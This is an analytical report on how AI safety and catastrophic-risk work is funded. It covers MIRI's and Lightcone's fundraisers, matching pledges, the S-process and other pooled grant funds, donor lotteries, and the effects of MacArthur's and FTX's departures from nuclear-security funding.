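| Lightcone, winter 2025–26 | $3 million, of which $2 million to carry on as before | $1.46 million through one donation site | 69 on that site | up to $325,000, at 12.5 cents per dollar |

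MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years (MIRI 2025). Its 350 donors gave $5,150 each on average, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks only about 50 people for gifts of roughly $5,000 or more, so the average is not a typical gift. If the other 300 gave $700 each, close to the survey's median, they supplied $210,000 and the 50 supplied nearly $1.6 million, or about $32,000 each. The 155 people who had given before provided 62% of the money, and 195 new donors provided the rest.

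With the match, MIRI reached 57% of its goal and expected to spend much of 2026 raising more. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the appeal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, and it now expects to hire with more confidence.

More depended on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeals. When it asked for $3 million in late 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank, and its head expected it to close or make very extensive cuts if the appeal raised less than $2 million. The appeal raised just over $2.1 million. The $3 million target included a deferred $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, which grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another pooled fund, covered in mid-2025. Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned in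 2025, and the appeal supplied at least two thirds of that difference.

A year later Lightcone Infrastructure again had less than a month's money left. It needed $2 million to carry on as before, and planned to close and sell Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million in donations and pledges. If it raised an amount in between, it would survive by mortgaging a neighbouring property, which would cost it $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, its page on the donation site Every.org, showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters. That is $58,000 above the $1.4 million minimum, and gifts by other routes probably widened the margin.

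Those 69 supporters gave about $21,000 each on average, far more than a typical small donation. Lightcone names part of its campus after a donor who gave $150,000, and it lists the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb among those who have donated or urged others to. One donor of $3,000 chose a sum that would fund Lightcone reasonably well if every LessWrong user followed the same policy, which is close to the 1/n rule. The same donor thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed would probably do more good elsewhere. People who give because they have used a service are unlikely to withdraw when a foundation starts funding it, so they behave more like the theory's warm-glow donors than like Ana and Ben.

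### Would the matching donor have given anyway?

A donation match adds nothing if the funder would have filled the charity's funding gap anyway, even if the funder matches every gift as promised. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* gives the example of a foundation that matches gifts to a charity up to $2.5 million and then covers whatever remains of a $5 million gap, so the charity gets $5 million however much the public gives.

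The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) matching pledges come closer to being genuine. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that an organisation can ask for some or all of its grant as a match, which it receives only as outside gifts arrive. Tallinn keeps any unclaimed money and has other uses for it. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists additional sums that its evaluators favoured beyond the round's budget, including up to $1.2 million more for METR.

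MIRI's entire 2025 recommendation of $1.6 million took the form of a matching pledge. Had MIRI not asked for a match, it would probably have received much of that sum unconditionally. It would have received less than the full amount, because the fund's software favours applicants who ask for a match.

The software multiplies the value that evaluators put on an organisation by a factor that reflects the outside money the pledge might bring. Suppose evaluators value every dollar to the organisation equally and expect it to claim the whole pledge. If the pledge matches outside gifts one to one, a $100,000 pledge comes with $100,000 of outside money, so the factor is 2. If it adds 25 cents per outside dollar, the same pledge comes with $400,000 and the factor is 5. Actual factors are smaller, since evaluators usually value later dollars less. The published method adjusts for the chance that an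 organisation won't claim its full pledge, but does not exclude gifts that donors would have made anyway.

That omission matters because the fund accepts gifts of any size from almost anyone except Tallinn and bodies he funds. A donor may have promised the money before the pledge existed, and doesn't need to have heard of the match. FAR.AI chose the 25-cent rate, so it needed about $2.9 million from others to claim its $719,000. A tenth of the $30 million it had announced from its funders would be enough if the money arrived in time and FAR.AI had not used its right to exclude particular donors. In that case, a small donor's $1,000 would not bring FAR.AI any extra money from Tallinn.

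Counting large gifts probably makes the matching scheme workable. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 29 groups received matching pledges and would have to raise about $15.4 million in total to claim them in full. Small donors may not give much more than that to all catastrophic-risk work in a year.

MIRI had no large foundation grant to count, so its match depended on individuals. They gave $515,000 before 25 December and $582,000 on 31 December, the last day. MIRI's final total exceeded the match limit by about $200,000, but it includes cheques and employers' contributions that arrived after the deadline. In January, MIRI had counted only just over $1.6 million. Without the last day's gifts, MIRI would also have lost roughly half a million dollars of Tallinn's matching money.

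It is unclear how many of those gifts the match attracted, since many Americans give in the last days of the tax year anyway. If the match raised giving by 19%, as in Karlan and List's trial, MIRI would have collected about $1.5 million without it. The match would then have brought in about $290,000 of new money from the public, or 18 cents for each dollar that Tallinn pledged.

The anonymous donor's offer makes it uncertain whether even the matching money secured by the public added to MIRI's total. On January's count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its goal, close to the $2.9 million the donor gave. With $100,000 less from the public in December, MIRI would also have lost $100,000 of matching money, and the gap would have been $3 million. If the donor was prepared to fill whatever gap remained, MIRI would have ended up with the same total, and the public's gifts in effect saved the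 donor money. If the public's response persuaded the donor to give, the 350 people brought in far more than their own $1.8 million. MIRI's account is compatible with both explanations.

Lightcone's match was worth much less, because Tallinn had helped to pay for Lightcone's settlement with the estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange. He treated his $1.7 million contribution as an advance and withholds half of any later funding recommended for Lightcone until he has recovered $1.29 million. Lightcone had asked for a match of 25 cents per dollar, so a $1,000 gift brought it $125 in matching cash and reduced what it owed Tallinn by $125.

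The fund pays out only when an organisation has earned at least $10,000 of matching money in a quarter, a threshold that a very small group can miss. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had a one-to-one match of up to $26,000. If it raised $9,900, it would get nothing from Tallinn, but another $100 would bring it $10,000 in matching money. Claiming the full match would pay its team for seven months.

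### What would move the total, and what would move one budget

The next table shows how much more small donors would have to give for various changes. The field totals cover the AI safety funders that Manifund tracks, at $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1,852 million in 2026. The last two columns show how many new donors would be needed if each gave about the survey's median, or the average that Giving What We Can's members record.

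| Change | Extra money | Donors at $700 a year | Donors at $4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field total for 2025 up 1% | $5.7 million | 8,100 | 1,400 |
| Field total for 2025 up 10% | $57 million | 81,000 | 14,000 |
| Field total for 2026 up 1% | $18.5 million | 26,000 | 4,600 |
| Field total for 2026 up 10% | $185 million | 265,000 | 46,000 |
| Lightcone stays open for a year | $1.4 million | 2,000 | 350 |
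| Lightcone carries on as before instead of mortgaging property | $600,000 | 860 | 150 |
| Modeling Cooperation claims its full match | $26,000 | 38 | 7 |

If small donors now give $11–24 million a year, they would have to give about two to three times as much to raise the 2026 total by 1%, and nine to eighteen times as much to raise it by 10%. In 2025, before the large funders expanded, the same increase in giving would have raised the total by more than three times as large a percentage. These estimates hold only if no large funder cuts its grants in response. If funders offset half of each new gift and spend the difference outside the field, small donors would have to increase their giving by twice as much.

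Giving What We Can's long-term aim is a million pledgers, about fifty times as many as it has now, giving $3 billion a year. If 13.5% of that went to catastrophic risks, as in 2020, it would provide about $400 million a year, over a fifth of the total funding expected for the field in 2026. Recruiting a few million-dollar donors would be a quicker way to raise that total by 1% than recruiting small donors.

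Small donors could keep one organisation open without giving more in total. Lightcone needed $1.4 million, which is between 6% and 13% of what small donors probably already give to the field, so they could supply it by redirecting existing donations. Another organisation may then go short. MIRI and Lightcone both appealed in December 2025, and MIRI did so on LessWrong, the site that Lightcone runs. Together they sought $9 million from overlapping groups of readers.

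Lightcone's donors had less reason than MIRI's to worry about funging, where large funders cut their grants in response to small gifts. Open Philanthropy had supplied $2.96 million over two years from 2023, but Good Ventures has since withdrawn from this kind of work. Lightcone also reports that other large funders, apart from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, either pay only for research or cannot support Lightcone. With so few large donors left, most of each small gift probably adds to Lightcone's budget.

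## Reports from pooled funds: how they decide and what they have moved

MIRI and Lightcone appealed to many of the same readers in December 2025, and each donor had to compare the two appeals alone. In pooled funds and shared grant rounds, a few people make such comparisons for all the donors. Their announcements record how they choose grants, how much they have paid out and to whom. The main questions about each fund or round are whether it brought new money into the field, gave more people a say in where the money went, or reached applicants whom the main donor had passed over.

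### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the S in S-process stands for simulation, because advisers and donors can try out many ways of dividing the money before they commit to one. Advisers usually estimate that a further dollar would do less good as an applicant's funding rises, because the first $50,000 may pay for the person the group most needs, while the fourth $50,000 may only add to its reserves.

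The software then gives the advisers turns. On each turn, it assigns a small sum from that adviser's share of the budget ($1,000 in one early round) to the applicant with the highest remaining value by the adviser's estimates. It counts what the other advisers have already assigned, so nobody pays twice for the same work. The turns continue until the money runs out.

The donor sets each adviser's share by making the same kind of estimate about the advisers. Tallinn might think that the first million dollars one adviser allocates would do a great deal of good and the third million much less. Everyone sees the provisional result, the advisers vote on which disagreements to discuss, and they revise their estimates until the last meeting.

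Suppose a donor has $300,000 and lets two advisers, Clara and David, allocate half each. For simplicity, the software assigns $50,000 per turn. The table shows, in points, how much good each adviser thinks the first, second and third $50,000 would do at each of three applicants.

| Applicant | Clara's estimates | David's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity lab | 10, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
| AI evaluation group | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
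| Nuclear policy institute | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

Clara first gives $50,000 to the lab (10 points), and David gives $50,000 to the institute (9). Clara then gives the lab its second $50,000 (8), and David gives the AI group its first (6). On the last two turns, Clara completes the lab's funding (6) and David gives the institute another $50,000 (5). The lab ends with $150,000, the institute with $100,000 and the AI group with $50,000.

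If the software had averaged the two advisers' estimates and funded the applicants with the highest averages, the AI group would have received $100,000 and the institute $50,000. Taking turns favours an applicant that one adviser rates very highly over one that both rate fairly highly. The grants also depend on how the donor divides the money between the advisers. If Clara had directed $250,000 and David $50,000, the grants would have been the same as under averaging.

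David gains nothing by exaggerating, since doubling all his numbers would leave their order unchanged, but he can gain by understating his interest in an applicant. If he enters 4 instead of 6 for the AI group's first $50,000, his second turn goes to the institute. Clara then pays for the AI group because she prefers it to a third grant for the lab, and David adds another $50,000. Each applicant ends with $100,000. By David's true estimates this is worth 31 points, compared with 29 when he reported them honestly. This is GiveWell's giver's dilemma, but between two advisers spending the same donor's money.

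Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, accepts that people can game the method a little. But he thinks they can't do so without it being obvious, and he credits the fund with shutting out those who try (Mowshowitz 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

The fund's 2025 grants illustrate the preference for enthusiasm. Six of that year's twelve advisers sat in the main track, three in a track on AI and freedom, and three in a track on AI and fairness. The fund recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in biological and social systems, and the Freedom Track's advisers accounted for all but $12,000 of it. The fund also recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, although two advisers publicly disowned the grant.

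To balance this, the fund ran an artificial adviser whose estimates were the average of everyone else's. This adviser directed $3.6 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: many advisers, few donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund pools judgement far more than money. Tallinn was the only donor in its 2025 round. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, funded four of the listed grants, worth about $1.5 million of the round's $21 million.

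The twelve advisers also had unequal influence. They found and ranked the applicants, but Tallinn decided how much each adviser's ranking counted. The fund had expected to distribute $2–4 million through each of the two smaller tracks, but the Freedom Track distributed $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. That averages about $4.7 million per Freedom adviser, $2.5 million per main-track adviser and $600,000 per Fairness adviser.

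The process may have led Tallinn to give more. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the rounds came to about $2 million in 2019, $19 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2023, but fell to $24 million in 2024. (Manifund's figure for 2024 is $41 million, perhaps because it counts money that Tallinn gave outside these rounds.) In at least eight of the twelve rounds up to 2025, the total exceeded the fund's advance estimate, though sometimes only slightly. The 2025 round recommended $34 million, against an estimate of $10–20 million. A donor who sees more good applications than he expected may well give more. But the fund may also announce cautious estimates on purpose, and Tallinn's wealth may have changed between the announcement and the decision.

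The $29 million that Moskovitz added to the 2026 round gave the fund more money for its applicants, but it increased the field's total funding only if Moskovitz would not otherwise have given it through Coefficient Giving or another route.

One 2026 adviser thought the fund was probably producing more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, this adviser complained about software bugs and colleagues whose curves did not match their views. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. Another adviser, who suspected that this described him, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

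The adviser's most important complaint for other donors was that recommendations took too little account of what Good Ventures would do, because the software did not highlight it and nobody trained advisers to consider it. Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it cannot or will not fund. When advisers overlook this, part of Tallinn's money ends up paying for Good Ventures' marginal grants. The problem does not arise with organisations that Good Ventures no longer supports, such as Lightcone, for which the 2025 round recommended $1.3 million.

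In response to some of these points, the fund's operators said that advisers had to skim all of roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but had to form opinions on only 50. The operators record every edit, and found four notes that the software had reverted or cut short. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid, but his overall view was still positive. He had spent far more than the suggested 30 hours in some rounds, and wrote that nobody could keep 200 applications in their head. He also said he would gladly have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round had to give.

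### Lightcone Commons: the same method with several donors

Lightcone Commons, run by Lightcone Infrastructure head Oliver Habryka, applies the method to a group of donors. Each donor and evaluator enters an order of preference, such as funding project Alpha until project Beta looks as good, then funding both until a third does. Donors can rank evaluators as well as projects. Donors who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets, according to the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026).

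Suppose one donor has $6 million to give and another has $2 million, and both want an institute to receive $100,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. If the smaller donor thinks the institute should have $150,000, that donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Without the smaller donor, the larger one would have paid the full $100,000. The smaller donor's first $25,000 therefore adds nothing to the institute's budget and frees $25,000 for the next project on the larger donor's list. The other $50,000 adds its full value to the budget. In the earlier formula, f is 1 for the shared part of the grant and 0 for the rest. Donors usually can't see funging happen, but here they can simulate the split on the website and see what the freed money would fund before they commit their own.

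Members of the nuclear consortium that Carnegie Corporation of New York organised also share the cost of proposals they agree on, but they have no formula for dividing it.

Under the rules, new donors may not add to the total. When one donor changes a budget, the others may change theirs in response, and the round closes only once everyone approves, so a large donor could give less because others had joined. Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, with recommendations by 22 October 2026. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the biggest donors, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to put in about $2 million each, and the rest was to come from smaller or anonymous donors. The best-known donors were already giving to this field.

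Lightcone Commons could spread decisions more widely. Habryka estimates that donors who bring their own evaluator may need only two or three hours per round, those who choose among unfamiliar evaluators about ten, and those who pick projects themselves about fifty. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, so an expert on DNA screening can rank only biosecurity projects.

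Habryka personally chooses the evaluators, except those whom donors bring. An evaluator earns 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, or $20,000 for every million. The fee rewards careful work if donors can recognise it, but otherwise it rewards persuasive writing. The platform takes a further 3%, so a $20 million round costs its donors about $1 million in fees unless large donors negotiate a discount.

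Applicants face fewer obstacles at Lightcone Commons than at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which cannot recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and companies, and its application has only four required sections. It has also imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. A small project can therefore get money from Tallinn and Moskovitz without knowing either of them, if one evaluator whom a donor trusts ranks it highly.

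### The Long-Term Future Fund and its donors

Between 2017 and 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $42,000, enough to pay one person for several months.

For a time the fund depended on Open Philanthropy, although most of its money came from others. Its chair joined Open Philanthropy's staff in 2021 and did both jobs, and Open Philanthropy paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds, the platform that housed the fund. Some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own staff thought necessary.

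In 2023 the two sides decided to separate. The chair agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a match of two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. *EA Funds organisational update*, which announced the change, gives the clearest public figures on the fund's finances. The fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its usual standard. It expected $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000, so it would have to turn away about $640,000 of good projects each month.

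The fund asked for an extra $213,000 a month, or $1.27 million in all, reasoning that the match would triple it. It overlooked the match's $3.5 million limit, which $1.75 million in donations would reach. To spend $6 million in six months, the fund needed $2.5 million from donors, about $1.78 million more than it expected.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in the same longtermist portfolio, which covers work meant to protect the long-run future. Each dollar from the public therefore brought the fund $3, including $2 of matching money that other grants lost, so f was −2. If a dollar did 10 units of good at the fund and 8 in Open Philanthropy's other grants, each matched dollar did a net 3 × 10 − 2 × 8 = 14 units of good. A donor who thought the match tripled the effect would have expected 30.

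Zabel wanted the match to give people outside Open Philanthropy more influence, so it excluded anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds it covered, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Tallinn's rounds were well above the second limit. In the second half of 2023, his rounds included a recommendation of about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, roughly what the fund had expected from six months of ordinary donations. Some of this public fund's money came from one of the field's largest donors.

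Zabel also gave the best evidence that the fund reached people the main donor had missed, writing that it had supported projects that Open Philanthropy's staff often thought valuable "but didn't encounter ourselves". Open Philanthropy had no obvious reason to flatter the fund, since she was explaining why its support would become less direct.

When the managers closed the fund in 2026, they had about $3.7 million left. They gave a quarter to the new Transformative AI Fund and set aside the rest for existing applicants and similar projects. Most of that was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where some of the managers planned to act as evaluators. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they felt people had given because they trusted particular managers. Lightcone waived its fees on this money. One reader replied that fees were the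 smaller conflict of interest, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

The same few people appear at several funds. Habryka has helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. He also worked on Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Lightcone ran in 2023 with Tallinn as its primary funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Habryka might assess an applicant again at another fund after turning them down at one. The number of funds therefore overstates how many independent opinions an applicant can get.

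Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund was better at attracting small donors. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The average gift was about $690, almost exactly the median in the Effective Altruism Survey. MIRI's appeal that December had a sixth as many donors but raised slightly more, because some of them gave tens of thousands of dollars. The fund's donors clearly liked having experts choose for them. It is harder to tell whether they gave more than they would have without the fund, since many might have chosen another charity on the same platform.

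### Donor lotteries

A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 lottery has a 5% chance of directing the whole pool. The benefit is that fewer donors need to research where to give.

Suppose 40 hours of research would let a donor do 20% more good. On a $5,000 gift, that improvement is worth another $1,000, or $25 for each hour of research. On $100,000, it is worth $20,000, or $500 an hour. Twenty people who each researched their own $5,000 gift would spend 800 hours to achieve what one lottery winner allocating the pooled $100,000 could achieve in 40.

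The organiser of the effective altruism movement's first donor lottery, held in the winter of 2016–17, promised a pool of $100,000 but then reduced it to $45,650. This guaranteed that one of the entrants would win and meant that he would not have to make up any difference. He wrote in *Donor lottery details* that he also dropped a planned 1% fee because he no longer bore any risk.

Later lotteries relied on a guarantor. *Announcing the 2017 Donor Lottery* explains that if people entered with $150,000 in total, their money would fill one block of $100,000 and half of another. If an entrant won the second block, the guarantor would add the missing $50,000. Each donor's chance of winning therefore depended only on their own gift and the size of the block.

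The draw can also pick a number that nobody holds. This happened in a $100,000 lottery in 2018–19, and the organisers kept the entrants' money as a reserve for later prizes. The two lotteries of 2019–20, for $100,000 and $500,000, both had winners, according to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019). Giving What We Can ran another lottery in 2023.

The first donor lottery winner gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in 2017 and $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting in 2020. *Donor Lottery Debrief*, the winner's own account, notes that allocating the money took more than three years. Both recipients were small, and large foundations seldom make grants like the one to the Czech group. But a winner with a full-time job may take a long time to give the money away, and some opportunities lapse in the meantime.

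Lotteries are not designed to bring in new money, and each draw leaves one person deciding for everyone. Supporters answer that every donor had a fair chance of being chosen, and that a winner can back new or risky projects without satisfying an institution. Sceptics ask why someone picked by chance should choose better than a fund's managers. A winner who shares this doubt can give the whole sum to a fund, so donors who would otherwise have used that fund lose little except time. Some people have worried that the custom of publishing detailed reasons pushes winners towards gifts that are easy to defend.

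### Speed: Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

Manifund can move money within days because each of its regrantors decides alone. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and it publishes projects and decisions as they happen. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, also tries to fill funding gaps quickly. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023.

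The shared grant rounds take much longer, though both have faster routes beside them.

| Route | Wait for an applicant who meets the deadline | Wait for one who just misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, yearly round | about 5 months | about 17 months |
| Lightcone Commons, quarterly round | 2 months | 5 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grant | usually paid within a month of approval | no deadline |
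| Lightcone Commons, direct grant | goal of 1–2 weeks | no deadline |
| Manifund | can be days | no deadline |

A speculation grant is an advance that one of the fund's chosen grantors approves. The software subtracts it from whatever the advisers later recommend, but if they recommend less, the organisation keeps the full advance. The fund's operators say that grantors approved more than $8 million in speculation grants in April and May 2026, while the main round was still under way. At Lightcone Commons, if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round favours it, the first $10,000 goes back into that grantor's budget, so a grantor who picks projects that evaluators later like can use the same money repeatedly.

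Fast decisions help applicants most when they need an answer by a certain date. A researcher with a job offer that expires in three weeks cannot wait for a yearly grant round. Staff of the Transformative AI Fund argue that people who don't hear back in time often take a safer path, such as a PhD. They also argue that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. Many large funders do not make grants that small.

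Manifund's regrantors helped to start Timaeus in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round, in the second half of that year, recommended $426,000 for the group. Timaeus would therefore probably have found money without Manifund, and the regrantors' fast grant may only have let it start a few months sooner. But the Fund's advisers may also have favoured Timaeus because it had already started.

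Regranting spreads decisions more widely than any of the shared rounds because each grantor can decide without anyone else's agreement. This also means that one person's mistake goes uncorrected at least until the money has gone out. Neither Manifund nor the Tactical Opportunities Fund relies mainly on small donors. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also supports slower programmes such as the Alignment Project, whose first call drew more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI.

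### What a fund's own account cannot prove

Funds report on the projects they supported and seldom on those they rejected. A reader can learn that 820 grants went out and that some recipients later did well, but not whether rejected applicants did equally well or whether the recipients would have found money elsewhere. Many organisations received their first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the staff of its successor, but another funder might have supported them if it had not.

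Early-stage grants make the difficulty worse. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. If one grant in forty turned out very well, the Long-Term Future Fund's record would depend on about twenty projects. Misjudging what would have happened to five of them without the grant would change the assessment of the fund, and the people best placed to judge are the managers who chose those projects.

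Outside evaluation helps donors a little. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that the organisation's researchers examined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it. They have not extended that judgement to the new fund, which has a different team. The old managers took the same view when they retired the name, because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Each time a fund changes managers, donors again have little evidence to judge it by. The new fund's staff have promised quarterly reports that cover the impact of grants as well as their number, and have asked donors to judge them by those reports.

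The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage in 2023 is a better test of what extra donations achieve than any list of successes. If the fund's forecast was right, for six months it turned away applicants its managers considered good enough, because it had run out of money. If most of those applicants soon found another funder, extra donations would mainly have saved them time and saved other funders money. If most gave up, each additional $42,000 from small donors would have paid for about one more project that nobody else was willing to support.

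## What happened when main donors left

The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023, less than a year after a much larger donor collapsed. Such departures are the closest thing the field has to a test of whether other donors make up for a lost one. The test is fair only if the donor left for reasons unrelated to the work it funded. If it left because the work was disappointing, other donors may hold back for the same reason.

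Three main donors have withdrawn from all or part of a field since 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest funder of work on nuclear weapons, gave its grantees about three years' notice. The FTX Future Fund, which funded work on AI, pandemics and much else, collapsed within a week. Good Ventures stopped funding a few kinds of work but kept funding the rest.

### How much of nuclear funding came from MacArthur

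The MacArthur Foundation's web page *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's spending on nuclear security at $460 million over three decades, and $100 million for the programme it ran from 2015 to 2020. The programme sought a worldwide agreement by 2030 to stop producing the uranium and plutonium used in weapons and get rid of existing stocks.

Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluated the programme for the MacArthur Foundation. They found that grantees had given officials usable policy ideas, kept unofficial talks going with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and helped close a plutonium facility in South Carolina. They saw no clear path from these results to a global agreement, largely because relations between the nuclear powers had deteriorated and the Trump administration distrusted treaties. In February 2021 MacArthur told its grantees that it was leaving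 the field, sooner than it had planned.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field run from about a third to more than half.

| Share | MacArthur's grants | All foundations' grants | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | $15 million a year | $47 million a year | Average for 2014–2020 |
| 45% | about $36 million | $81 million | Year not given |
| 54% | about $28 million | $51.9 million | 2018 |

The first row comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), written when Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group. Longview Philanthropy quoted the other two shares when it announced its own nuclear programme, and MacArthur's dollar amounts in those rows were calculated by multiplication.

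Much of the difference comes from the choice of years. Between October 2014 and June 2020 MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million, or about $17.5 million a year. A year in which it gave $28 million or $36 million was well above its average, probably because it made several two- or three-year grants that year.

The field's total is just as uncertain. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the betting site Manifold, lists $83.7 million for 2018 from the funders group's database. Longview's figure for the same year, from the same group's data, is $51.9 million. Late reports from foundations or a broader definition of nuclear work could explain the gap. MacArthur's $28 million would be 33% of the larger total.

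The sources also bias MacArthur's share upward. Gienapp and colleagues took its giving from its own complete accounts, and other funders' giving from a database that relies on foundations to report their grants and omits anonymous donors.

Judged by its average giving, MacArthur's departure removed $15–18 million a year from nuclear work, about a third of the field's foundation funding. Some organisations depended on MacArthur more than that share suggests. The Arms Control Association, a Washington think tank with a budget of $1.6 million, had just received $400,000 from MacArthur for one year.

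### The replacement that fell through

Toma expected the loss to be much smaller because a new funder, Longview, expected to give around $10 million a year. MacArthur had also promised a final round of "capstone" grants worth about $10 million a year until 2023. With the $32 million given by the rest of the field, foundations would provide about $52 million a year while the capstone lasted and $42 million afterwards, $5 million below the old level.

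Longview had begun looking at nuclear grants in December 2021. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a research group in Washington. It set no fixed budget, but expected to be able to fund $10 million in grants if Robichaud and a colleague found enough good ones.

Most of this money was to come from the FTX Future Fund. When the fund collapsed in November 2022, Longview had about $500,000 left to spend on nuclear policy in 2023, a twentieth of what it had planned. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants soon afterwards and did not step in. On Toma's figures, the expected annual funding gap after 2023 grew from $5 million to about $14.5 million. Toma's paper, written five months before the collapse, had cited FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as a donor who understood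 political power.

A forecast of a funding gap should allow for the chance that promised replacement money never arrives. If Longview's $10 million had a four in five chance of arriving, leaving a gap of $5 million with it or $15 million without it, the expected gap was $7 million (0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $15 million). Nuclear organisations that planned for a $5 million gap were relying on a donor whose wealth came from one cryptocurrency company.

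### A $2,000 grant

The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests gifts from rich and ordinary donors to spend on rare opportunities, perhaps centuries from now. Its managers had named the departure of a major funder as one possible use of the money. They asked the research staff of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, whether the fund should respond to MacArthur's exit.

According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, the fund could spend only about 0.1% of its money that year, some $2,000, which implies that it held roughly $2 million. The researchers thought a grant of this size to an organisation working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic, so they proposed using the money to find out how large the gap was and whom it threatened. The fund paid the $2,000 for what became Toma's paper.

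Paying for analysis to guide other funders makes sense for a very small budget. Founders Pledge roughly estimated the gap at more than $7 million, and a $2,000 analysis is worthwhile if it makes $7 million of other funders' grants even 0.03% more useful. But that depends on other funders having money to spend, and after November 2022 the most important of them did not. Founders Pledge later thought it might have been better to pay for a more quantitative forecast. Even if the managers had emptied the fund, it would have covered a $5 million annual gap for less than five months.

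### What the nuclear organisations lost

MacArthur's capstone totalled about $30 million, including $12.8 million in flexible grants for ten "anchor" organisations, which could spend the money on rent and salaries as well as on projects. The capstone's evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that all ten anchor organisations had tried to raise other money and nearly half had succeeded, though any amount counted as success. Most of the ten, including those that had found money, doubted that they could go on working as before.

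The capstone also spent $5.5 million to bring new people into the field. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. If this was common, MacArthur's exit undid part of what the foundation was paying for in the same years.

Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evaluation does not count the people who left the field, so it neither confirms nor refutes this. Of its 62 interviews, 32 were with capstone grantees and 30 with outsiders such as nuclear experts and funders. The whole nuclear programme had supported 94 organisations, and the evaluated parts of the capstone supported at most 33 of them. The other sixty or so lost MacArthur's money sooner, and closures and departures would be easiest to find among them.

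Larger organisations could absorb the loss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the biggest, spent $19.5 million in 2022 against revenue of $14 million, but had net assets of $79 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also coped better than it had feared. In *'A big blow'*, its director, Tierney (2021), wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about losing one of its longest-standing funders. Two and a half years later, in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, he described its operations as very stable. His appeal may have helped, or it may have overstated the danger. The head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, by contrast, called the exit disruptive in the same article, though she was grateful for three years to prepare.

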